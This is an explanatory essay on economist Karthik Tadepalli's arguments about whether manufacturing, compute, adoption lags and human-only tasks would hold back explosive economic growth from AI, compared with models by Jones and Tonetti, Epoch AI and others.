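# Karthik Tadepalli on bottlenecks to explosive economic growth from AI

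## What is explosive growth, and what has Tadepalli said about it?

Karthik Tadepalli is an economist at GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. He writes about AI, technological progress and growth in developing countries. His work bears on a dispute among economists about whether the world economy would grow about ten times as fast as it does now if AI learned to do most of the work that people do. They call growth this fast explosive growth. A bottleneck, which is an input or task that limits total output however much the others improve, might hold it back.

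### How fast is explosive?

The usual threshold for explosive growth comes from a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that reviewed the arguments. The American Enterprise Institute's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* restates their definition as an order-of-magnitude increase over historic rates, or growth in world GDP of 30% a year. The institute, a Washington think tank, is skeptical of explosive growth, so the definition is common ground. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper by Epoch AI, the research group behind it, sets a slightly different threshold of ten times the growth rates of today's frontier economies. Rich countries grow at about 2% a year, so a tenfold increase would bring them to about 20%. The 30% figure fits the world as a whole, which grows at about 3%.

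At an annual growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 35 years at 2% and about 2.6 years at 30%. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply world output nearly fourteenfold, an increase that would take almost 90 years at 3%.

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the annual meeting of the IMF and World Bank that the company's internal models projected that US output would rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). That is about 10% a year over four years. Clark acknowledged that the figure sounds "very outlandish". At 30% a year, output would reach about $86 trillion over the same period.

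### Why some models predict it

The output of an economy without AI is commonly written as *Y* = *A* · *K*ᵅ · *L*¹⁻ᵅ, where *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is labour and *A* is the stock of ideas about how to use them. Such an economy can use its output to buy more machines, but it can't quickly add workers. If α is a third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, because the same number of people must work all of them. Each further doubling costs twice as much and brings the same 26%. Eventually investment only just covers the wear on existing machines, and growth from adding capital stops.

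AI changes that if it can do what people do, because firms can then buy labour in the form of chips and the software that runs on them. Doubling machines and AI workers together doubles output, and firms can reinvest the proceeds in more of both. Designs can be reused for free, so doubling machines and workers while also improving designs more than doubles output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it is one of three drivers of explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu identify.

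Their other two drivers concern speed. One is how fast the AI workforce could expand. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites Epoch AI's figure that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while the human workforce grows by around 1%. But fast accumulation requires AI workers that earn back their cost quickly, as a toy calculation shows. If every dollar of AI and machinery yields a dollar of output a year, the economy invests 40% of its output, and 10% of the stock wears out annually, then output grows by 0.4 − 0.1, or 30% a year. With numbers closer to today's capital stock (a third of a dollar of output per dollar of capital, 25% of output invested and 5% of the stock wearing out), growth is only about 3%. So for growth to be explosive, labour has to be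 cheap as well as accumulable.

The remaining driver is a one-off jump. If automation eventually made the world ten times richer and then added nothing more, growth would average 2.3% a year if the gain took a century, which nobody would call explosive, but about 30% a year if it took nine years. Such a jump needs no permanent feedback. This matters for the bottleneck debate because an argument that explosive growth couldn't last does not show that it couldn't happen for a few years.

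The feedback could become strongest in research. Davidson and colleagues describe a simple model from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which the growth rate of a machine's capability, *A*, equals *A* raised to the power φ. If φ is negative, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and growth fades towards zero. If φ is zero, growth is steady. If φ is positive, growth speeds up as capability rises, and in the model capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Two forces determine φ. Good ideas get harder to find, which lowers it, and more capable machines do better research, which raises it.

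Davidson and colleagues put this into a model of the whole economy, in which AI works in production, software research and chip design, and output is used to buy more computing power. They find that whether growth explodes depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks that AI performs. With estimates from earlier studies, the threshold for explosive growth is 13% if AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, while 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward that threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

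The 13% figure is less startling than it looks, for two reasons. First, "explosive" here has a stricter mathematical meaning, which is growth that keeps accelerating without limit. An economy just past the threshold could take many decades to explode, and could spend much of that time growing well below 30% a year, though in one illustrative calibration, where AI does all software research and a little of everything else, the explosion arrives within six years. Second, the model contains no bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues chose a formula in which abundant AI output can always make up for scarce human output, and they acknowledge that this rules out slow human tasks holding everything back. They consider such bottlenecks important, but reply that AI might take over new tasks fast enough to outrun them.

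Few researchers who take explosive growth seriously are certain it will happen. Tom Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, found it plausible by 2100 but "far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu also thought it plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* argues against both those who are sure it can't happen and those who are sure it will.

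### What a bottleneck does

Suppose a new product takes ten months, five to design and five to build. AI that designs instantly cuts the total to five months, so a firm can bring out twice as many products a year. After that, building is the bottleneck, and only speeding it up will let the firm bring out products faster.

Aghion, Jones and Jones write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They apply this to research as well as production. A laboratory that automates most of the steps towards a discovery still has to wait for the steps it hasn't automated, so automating most tasks can affect growth very differently from automating all of them.

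A bottleneck can be temporary, and growth can still rise despite it, as in the example, where output doubled. To keep world economic growth below 30%, a bottleneck has to bind before gains elsewhere have added up to much, and it has to persist despite the money and effort that would go into removing it.

### From development economics to AI

Tadepalli came to these questions from the study of poor countries. He grew up in Bangalore and did his PhD in economics at the University of California, Berkeley, where, according to his fellow's page at the Roots of Progress Institute, he combined development economics with the economics of science and technology. He also consulted for GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence. Between June 2022 and January 2025, he posted regularly on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Most of those posts are about development,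 including posts on paying farmers not to burn their crops and on adapting to climate change, and a three-part series on what economists know about growth in low- and middle-income countries.

In Ideas in Development's *How two research institutes, founded in 1973, changed Taiwan and Brazil*, Tadepalli describes one of his case studies, in which a Taiwanese public institute licensed chip technology from RCA, an American electronics company. He argues that the blueprints alone would have helped a bit, but that the bigger gain came from the engineers the institute sent to work in RCA's factories, where they picked up know-how that no document contained. Some of them went on to lead Taiwan's largest chipmakers. AI doesn't come up in the conversation, but cases like this might lead an economist to doubt that good ideas turn into output by themselves.

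Tadepalli is now a Research Scholar at GovAI, which says he studies the economic effects of transformative AI, including how to design economic evaluations of AI models. He has still written only a little about AI and growth, and it is scattered. At the Roots of Progress Institute, he planned a blog about technology policy in developing countries, but two of the five essays on his page there are about AI research. His blog is now called *Beyond Imitation*.

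| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | *Growth theory for EAs – reading list and summary* (EA Forum) | What different growth models imply for AI and for poor countries |
| 2025 or later | Forum comment on a possible AI crash | Whether the US government would prop up AI companies |
| After 15 April 2026 | Forum comment on AI forecasts | His change of mind about AI progress |
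| Undated | *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (blog) | Why one AI company has sped up |
| Undated | *How could we ban recursive self-improvement?* (blog) | Policy on AI that builds better AI |

The title of the essay on Anthropic states its thesis, which bears on the research feedback described above. If computing power for research explains much of the company's acceleration, part of the speed-up came from an input that Anthropic paid for, and AI contributed less to the research than the raw pace suggests. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, writes in its note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that the most uncertain link in this feedback is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

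### The change of mind

For years Tadepalli thought AI was "a nothingburger", as he put it in a forum comment that sides with Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). He recalled a well-known forecast, the "bio anchors" report, as putting human-level AI at 2047, which he had found "ludicrously optimistic". He now thinks he was wrong and the AI safety community was right about the pace of progress or, if anything, underestimated it. He left open how much that community had done to reduce the risks.

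The comment is about what AI can do, which people often confuse with how much those abilities would raise growth. An economist can expect AI to outperform every human scientist within a few years and still forecast growth of 5%, because factories and power stations take time to build. Another can accept that such an AI would bring 30% growth but doubt that anyone will build it soon. Tadepalli has given up his doubts about AI's progress, but in the comment he does not withdraw what he wrote in 2024 about the limits on turning that progress into output.

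Bottlenecks could limit both AI capabilities and economic growth. METR lists several that could end an acceleration in capabilities, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. It doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Their analysis dates mostly from June 2026. So AI can have impressive abilities while growth stays modest, at least for a while. It is not yet clear from the figures whether this reflects a bottleneck or the ordinary delay before a new technology spreads.

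### Which parts of the bottleneck case are his

In the 2024 reading list, Tadepalli uses existing growth models to identify two limits on growth from AI. Slow manufacturing can hold growth back if new technology has to take the form of machines, and AI will have less effect on growth if firms are slow to adopt it. He also writes that growth models never prove anything true and are only stories told in precise language. This caution applies to the 13% threshold and to his own two limits.

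A third passage in the list, which summarises a 2011 paper by Charles Jones, comes close to a broader argument about bottlenecks. Tadepalli explains that most goods need many inputs, so a shortage of even one can reduce total output. But he uses this idea to explain how modest differences in productivity between countries can grow into huge gaps in income, and he doesn't extend it to AI.

Other economists made that extension. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that weak links, essential tasks that improve slowly, will restrain the explosion. Others have also raised the Baumol effect, by which activities with slow productivity growth become relatively more expensive and take up more of what people spend. The Gradient cites Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson for evidence that uneven innovation has slowed US productivity growth. Erdil and Besiroglu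 treat regulation as a serious possible constraint, and AEI points to demand, since 30% growth would mean massive increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing. The reading list doesn't discuss any of this in connection with AI, and it puts no ceiling on growth. In it, Tadepalli says that effective altruists overrate the idea-based growth model, in which long-run growth comes from new ideas that everyone can reuse. He thinks that models built around machines lead to different conclusions about AI, and he promised to back up that claim "another day".

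## Could physical production hold growth back even if AI supplies the ideas?

Tadepalli thinks effective altruists overrate the idea-based growth model, but his 2024 reading list also explains why economists adopted it. In older models, growth came from accumulating machines and eventually faded, so they couldn't account for two centuries of steady growth. The economist Paul Romer solved this problem by making growth depend on ideas. Unlike a tractor, which can plough only one field at a time and eventually breaks down, a tractor design can be used by every factory in the world forever.

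In a common version of the model, the stock of ideas *A* grows at a rate proportional to *R* / *A*ᵝ, where *R* is research effort and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth steady, but Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that β is far above zero. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond quotes their conclusion that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. They estimate that productivity grows about 0.32 times as fast as research effort, which works out to 1.7% a year, or a doubling roughly every 40 years.

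If AI could do everything a researcher does, research effort might grow as fast as the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months. By the same arithmetic, productivity would then double every 22 months, growing more than 40% a year. This illustration is generous because it treats chips as full replacements for scientists and assumes that discoveries turn into output immediately. Tadepalli disputes the second assumption.

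In a 2019 paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out the role of automated research more carefully by adding automation to both production and research in the idea-based model. Automating production fits recent American experience but doesn't change growth dramatically. Automating research can, because the economy can then build more researchers. New ideas raise output, higher output lets the economy build more machine researchers, and those researchers find more ideas. Tadepalli accepts that this follows from the model, and he thinks the paper has strongly influenced how effective altruists picture an AI takeoff.

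### From designs to machines

Tadepalli objects that people don't use ideas directly. Passengers "fly on an actual airplane", and somebody has to build it. If growth comes from ideas alone, AI's effect on growth depends only on how many ideas it can generate, but if technology works through machines, the effect also depends on how productively factories can make them. AI could generate a thousand new technologies, he writes, and growth would remain slow if nobody could manufacture them productively. He makes this argument in a single paragraph and doesn't quantify it.

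Tadepalli takes the argument from a 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, in which technology advances when machines take over people's tasks (automation) and when they get better at the tasks they already do. Such capital-embodied models had long been out of favour because of Uzawa's theorem. Under the theorem, an economy can grow steadily, with capital and output rising in step, only if technical progress works like an increase in the number of workers. That seemed to rule out better machines as the source of America's steady growth.

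Machines and people mostly complement each other, so as machines improve and their tasks become cheaper, firms spend a smaller share of their money on those tasks. On its own, this would shrink capital's share of income, which was fairly stable for most of the last two centuries. Automation pushes the share back up by giving machines more tasks. In Jones and Liu's model the two effects exactly cancel, so growth can be steady.

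A formula from Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows how the cancelling works. He applies it to research budgets, but the logic is the same. Let γ be the share of tasks that machines do and *C* their cost advantage over people. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, machines' share of spending is 1 / (1 + √*C* · (1 − γ)/γ). When machines do half the tasks and have no cost advantage, they get half the spending. If they become four times as cost-effective, their share of spending drops to a third. If their share of tasks then rises to two thirds, their share of spending returns to a half.

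Uzawa's theorem is no longer a reason to dismiss capital-embodied models, but they may still be wrong about AI, since idea-based models can match the same steady growth. Tadepalli warns that a totally incorrect theory could reproduce the facts by chance.

Some direct evidence suggests that machines matter as much as Tadepalli thinks. In their preliminary study of key US sectors, Jones and Tonetti find that past productivity growth came mainly from improvements in capital. On individual tasks, the productivity of machines grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. But this is better evidence that technology works through machines than that manufacturing holds it back. Much of the improvement in machines comes from better designs, which AI could supply, and AI could also work on manufacturing methods. Tadepalli's argument therefore holds only if manufacturing improves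 more slowly than AI thinks of things to make. That seems plausible, given that Taiwan's engineers had to learn chipmaking on RCA's factory floor, but he doesn't try to show it.

New designs also spread only as fast as firms buy new machines. If 5% of machines wear out each year and the total stock grows by 3%, a design used in every new machine would take about eight and a half years to reach half the stock. Electricity took much longer. The first commercial power station dates from 1882, and electricity overtook steam as a source of power in the US economy only in 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Software is the big exception, because an update can improve machines that are already running.

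### How much investment 30% growth would take

How much manufacturing limits growth depends on how much capital an economy needs to produce its output. The following illustration is not Tadepalli's. If capital *K* is to grow at rate *g* while a fraction δ of it wears out each year, the economy has to build new capital worth (*g* + δ)*K* each year, which is (*g* + δ) · *K*/*Y* as a share of output *Y*. The shares below assume δ is 5%.

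| Growth of capital | Capital worth 3 years of output | 2 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| 30% | 105% | 70% | 35% |

In the first column, which is close to today's economy, 30% growth is impossible because the world would have to invest more than it produces. With capital worth one year of output, the required investment falls to 35% of output, which is high but imaginable. The ratio of capital to output can also be read as the time an economy would need to reproduce its capital if it consumed nothing. If its capital is worth three years of output, that would take three years.

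The table implies that even at today's ratio of capital to output, an economy that invested 40% of its output could expand its capital by about 8% a year, and output could keep pace if AI removed the shortage of workers. That is well short of explosive growth but far above the world economy's current growth rate. The ratio could also fall. If ideas raised the output of each machine by 15% a year and capital also grew by 15% a year, output would grow by about 32% a year, and the required investment would start at 60% of output instead of 105%. After eight years, the ratio would have fallen from three to about one. An improvement of 15% a year would be extraordinary by historical standards, but the dispute is about whether AI could produce rates like that.

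A model built around machines doesn't have to imply slow growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) take a capital model they teach undergraduates, automate the labour in it, and get a short-term growth explosion. They doubt this will happen, but they stress that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. How far the capital model departs from an idea-based one depends mostly on how productive machines become and how fast factories can reproduce them.

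Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation essay, thinks this kind of model produces explosive growth too easily. Once AI replaces workers, labour drops out of the formula *Y* = *A* · *K*ᵅ · *L*¹⁻ᵅ. If α equals 1, output is proportional to capital and growth never has to slow. If α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in, and if it is above 1, output goes to infinity. He finds it implausible to base a forecast on a result that depends so heavily on the exact value of α.

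The knife edge matters a great deal for growth that goes on forever, but much less for a ten-year burst. If α is 0.95 and capital starts out growing at 30% a year, its growth slows only to about 26% by the time capital has increased tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu instead argue that more output also pays for more research. On Bloom and colleagues' estimate, this adds 0.32 to the returns from accumulation, so the total exceeds 1 whenever α is above 0.68.

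Hammond replies that without a major breakthrough, the 0.32 would shrink towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. He compares AI researchers to Qatar's guest workers, who are so plentiful that an extra one adds little. The comparison is weak, because an automated economy would build more equipment as it added AI workers. Returns would collapse only if something else, perhaps land or copper, stayed scarce while machines and AI both multiplied. Moll and Imas list the absence of scarce physical inputs among the assumptions that double-digit growth requires.

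He also argues that increasing returns in one industry needn't add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but customers tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, and not all ideas about making pizza apply to hamburgers. This is a reasonable objection to some extent against a model with a single stock of ideas, but it is weaker if the same AI can also develop ideas for making hamburgers.

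### Research needs machines too

The supply of ideas may also depend on physical production. Jones counts microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators alongside AI as inputs to research. A team designing a cancer drug needs electron microscopes and mass spectrometers, and then has to test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI researchers likewise need chips to run their experiments.

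Tadepalli has written about that case. In November 2026, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

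Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. He uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵, with AI workers counting as labour. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. Once he accounts for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but training a finished model and running experiments are different uses of chips, so both could be right.

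In that formula, a fixed supply of chips slows research but doesn't limit how fast it can go. A hundred times as much research labour, with the same chips, would still speed progress up nearly thirteenfold. But Tadepalli also writes that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, which suggests a tighter limit than the formula does. He says his main result doesn't depend on the exact equation. If he is right, factories matter earlier than his 2024 argument implied, because the economy needs their output to find new ideas as well as to use them.

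Chip supply doesn't tightly limit the leading AI companies yet. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Lenders and investors have kept up with the companies' needs so far, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the leading companies can grow faster than the world's chip production only while other firms hold most of the chips. Once the leaders have a much larger share, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total production. At its current pace, Anthropic's spending would pass $1 trillion a year early in 2029, a figure the whole industry's annual investment is only now approaching. METR found no obvious bottleneck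 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that doesn't rule out one that starts limiting growth in 2028 or 2029.

### Whether robots could loosen the limit

Tadepalli's reading list also includes a reply to his own argument. If manufacturing holds growth back, advanced robotics could raise growth more than a large number of new ideas would, because robots help turn ideas into newer and better machines. He treats this as a reason to use AI for different tasks.

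Two years later he is more optimistic about machines, at least for poor countries. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026) expects "AI-embodying capital", such as self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots, to become the new engine of their growth. He argues that educating a workforce takes decades, while a country can accumulate machines quickly, perhaps just by importing them. He credits the model to Proenca (2026). In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca takes transformative AI as given and argues that poor countries should try to own as many of the robots as they can.

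This is compatible with what he wrote in 2024. One country can import its tractors, but explosive growth concerns world output, and the world has to build its own. Paying for that investment is also hard. Tadepalli notes that East Asian governments financed their industrial growth by forcing people to save at very low interest rates, and he expects AI investment to push real interest rates up, perhaps enough to cause a debt crisis in poorer countries. The investment shares in the table above would require saving on at least the East Asian scale. He calls these views "takes" worth very little and says he has no special insight into the subject.

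Production could also rise before there are many robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, who might wear sensors so that it can guide them. Manual workers could then approach or exceed the productivity of today's best. If that doubled the output of existing factories across the economy, capital would be worth one and a half years of output instead of three, and 30% growth would require investing 53% of output instead of 105%. But this gain happens only once, and further growth would again need more or better machines.

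How far robots could loosen the limit depends on their cost, speed, lifespan and failure rate, which determine how much capital each unit of output needs. Factory work demands very low failure rates. A robot that packed each part correctly 96% of the time would have an even chance of failing at least once within 17 parts.

In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, the roboticist Ryan Julian calls robots "the ultimate capital good" but says robotic home health aides and mechanics are still a long way off. Finshots' *Why capital is moving from bits to atoms* reports that Chinese factories are testing humanoids for sorting, assembly and other jobs, but the industry is small. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, had revenue of about $250 million in 2025, although investors briefly valued it at more than $50 billion when its shares began trading. The AI industry invests roughly 4,000 times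 Unitree's revenue each year. A robot maker of Unitree's size would have to double its sales twelve times to match that investment, which would take twelve years if sales doubled annually and six if they quadrupled annually, as Anthropic's spending on computing has.

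## Would the tasks AI cannot do hold down the whole economy?

An economy full of robots might still need people for some work, such as calming a frightened patient or deciding which product to make. If people got no faster at that work, it could limit total output no matter how quickly everything else improved.

Tadepalli's 2024 reading list applies this idea only to poor countries. His essay on Anthropic comes closer to applying it to AI, but its formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough AI labour could make up for any shortage of chips. A hard limit requires an elasticity below 1, which Jones and Tonetti assume.

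### Weak links and the Baumol effect

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than its 1970s equivalent, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. That decision is a weak link that limits how much the economy can produce, no matter how much anyone is willing to pay.

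The economist William Baumol illustrated the Baumol effect in the 1960s with a string quartet, which needs four players for as long as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep buying nearly as many concerts, concerts take up a growing share of spending. Activities count towards economic growth in proportion to what people spend on them, so overall growth slows towards the rate of the activities where productivity grows slowly.

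When the elasticity is below 1, the two occur together. When it is above 1, concerts still get more expensive, but audiences switch to recordings and spend less of their money on concerts, so the quartet is no longer a weak link even though it plays no faster.

### How high the ceiling is

A standard formula combines the output of automated tasks, *A*, with that of human tasks, *H*:

*Y* = [*a*·*A*ʳ + (1 − *a*)·*H*ʳ]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

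Here *a* is the weight of the automated tasks and *s* is the elasticity of substitution. *A* and *H* both start at 1, so *Y* does too. If *s* is below 1, *r* is negative, and *A*ʳ shrinks towards zero as *A* grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*) · *H*.

Suppose AI takes over tasks with a weight of 70% and performs them in unlimited quantities. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and output can reach at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its original level. At an elasticity of 0.2, the limit is 1.35 times. These limits assume that people displaced by AI do no other work. If people did all the work to begin with, and the displaced 70% all moved to the remaining tasks, *H* and each limit would be about 3.3 times as high.

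The table also shows how many years the economy could grow at 30% before reaching each ceiling. It includes the elasticities that Jones and Tonetti (0.3) and Epoch AI (0.606) use in the models discussed below.

| Elasticity | Limit if displaced workers stay idle | Years of 30% growth | Limit if they all move | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.35 times | 1.1 | 4.5 times | 5.7 |
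| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 2.0 | 5.6 times | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 4.6 | 11 times | 9.2 |
| 0.606 | 6.4 times | 7.1 | 21 times | 11.6 |

So output can grow explosively for several years even if it has a ceiling, though the growth wouldn't be even. Suppose *A* triples every year, which is close to the recent growth of AI computing power, while *s* is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle. Output grows by 88% in the first year, 41% in the second, 16% in the third and 6% in the fourth. The human tasks' share of spending climbs from 30% to 79% after two years and 97% after four, which is the Baumol effect. By the fifth year, growth is back to about 2%, but the economy is more than three times its starting size.

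Erdil and Besiroglu use the same reasoning in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) to argue that Baumol effects need not prevent a burst of fast growth.

Jones and Tonetti apply this kind of calculation to today's economy and get much smaller gains. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinite productivity in all its tasks would raise GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 0.9% at 0.3. If the same happened to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 18% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple at 0.75.

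The calculation gives a surprisingly small gain of 18% from infinite output in a third of the economy, partly because it holds everything else fixed. In effect, displaced cognitive workers stay idle and the infinite supply of thinking produces no new inventions. The first assumption is roughly right over a year or two, since an accountant can't become an electrician overnight, but it is much too pessimistic over ten years.

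### What 70 years of automation suggest

The main part of Jones and Tonetti's paper drops both assumptions. In their model, either machines or people can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research into more ideas. The tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

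To calibrate the model, the researchers needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

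Switching a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but existing machines had still improved as fast as they did, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because the tasks still done by hand would have held back the whole economy.

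The latest full version of the paper, from March 2026, has two projections. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the second projection reaches 13% by 2040.

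So even if the best-known argument for weak links is right, they would delay explosive growth by about two decades in the fast case and much longer in the slow one, but wouldn't rule it out.

Which case applies depends on Φ, their measure of how strongly extra output leads to still more output through ideas, machines and automation. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. They approximate Φ as (0.5% + 1.43*x*)/3%, where *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, Φ is about 2. At the historical rate of 1.7%, it is just under 1, and an *x* of 1.75% would raise it above 1. But with Φ so close to 1, growth would speed up so slowly that the difference wouldn't show for generations.

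The result is sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates, and Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the gap between how fast machines and workers improved in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. That would undo much of their evidence that better machines drove past growth. It would also lower Φ, making the slow projection even slower.

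Their elasticity of 0.3 has more support. Most estimates of how easily capital can replace labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for individual tasks should be lower. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers rose to 4.3% in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if computing became abundant while the work around it stayed scarce. But Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, so the share may rise again, as it did in the late 1990s.

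### Why Epoch AI's model gives much faster growth

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model also has an elasticity below 1, and it still produces very fast growth. In the model, investment in chips and research increases AI's effective computing power, which lets AI do more tasks and so raises output. According to Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do between 50% and 70% of them.

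Under the GATE model's default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. The hosts of *techno prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, found that number hard to believe. Epoch AI doesn't believe it either, and added three optional assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers can't switch to other tasks. With all three turned on, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and still explosive around full automation.

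GATE's higher elasticity explains some of its difference from Jones and Tonetti, but its faster automation explains more. If AI performs 30% of tasks without limit and the displaced workers move to the other 70%, the formula above implies that output rises to about 2.5 times its starting level at GATE's elasticity. Spread over four years, that is 25% growth a year, close to GATE's own figure. Lowering the elasticity to 0.3 cuts growth to 14% a year. Keeping GATE's elasticity but spreading the same automation over 40 years cuts growth to 2.3% a year.

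Automation is fast in GATE because the model assumes enormous investment. In its simulations, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while the industry's investment is only now approaching $1 trillion a year. Jones and Tonetti, by comparison, fix investment in all kinds of capital at 20% of output. GATE also leaves out robotics, which makes physical work too easy to automate, and ignores the time firms take to adopt new technology. But it leaves out general productivity growth too, so AI's discoveries in other fields add nothing to output in the model.

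Jones also helped write a scenario that falls between the two, the "extreme" case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In this case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. US growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the paper's "modest" case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline.

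### How fast the human tasks could shrink

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as teaching kindergarten, rewiring an old building and looking after a confused patient at night. The ceiling on economic output depends heavily on how many such jobs there are. With their elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, raising the automated share from 70% to 95% lifts the ceiling from 5.6 to 72 times today's output, if displaced workers move into the remaining jobs. The higher ceiling would allow 16 years of 30% annual growth.

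Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), argues that the set of tasks only humans can do could shrink much faster than in the past. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves every task in a fixed pattern, so nobody can aim research at the worst bottleneck. Coey writes that in practice people would have an intense incentive to target it. The Baumol effect strengthens his point, because the more people spend on a human task, the more a firm can earn by automating it.

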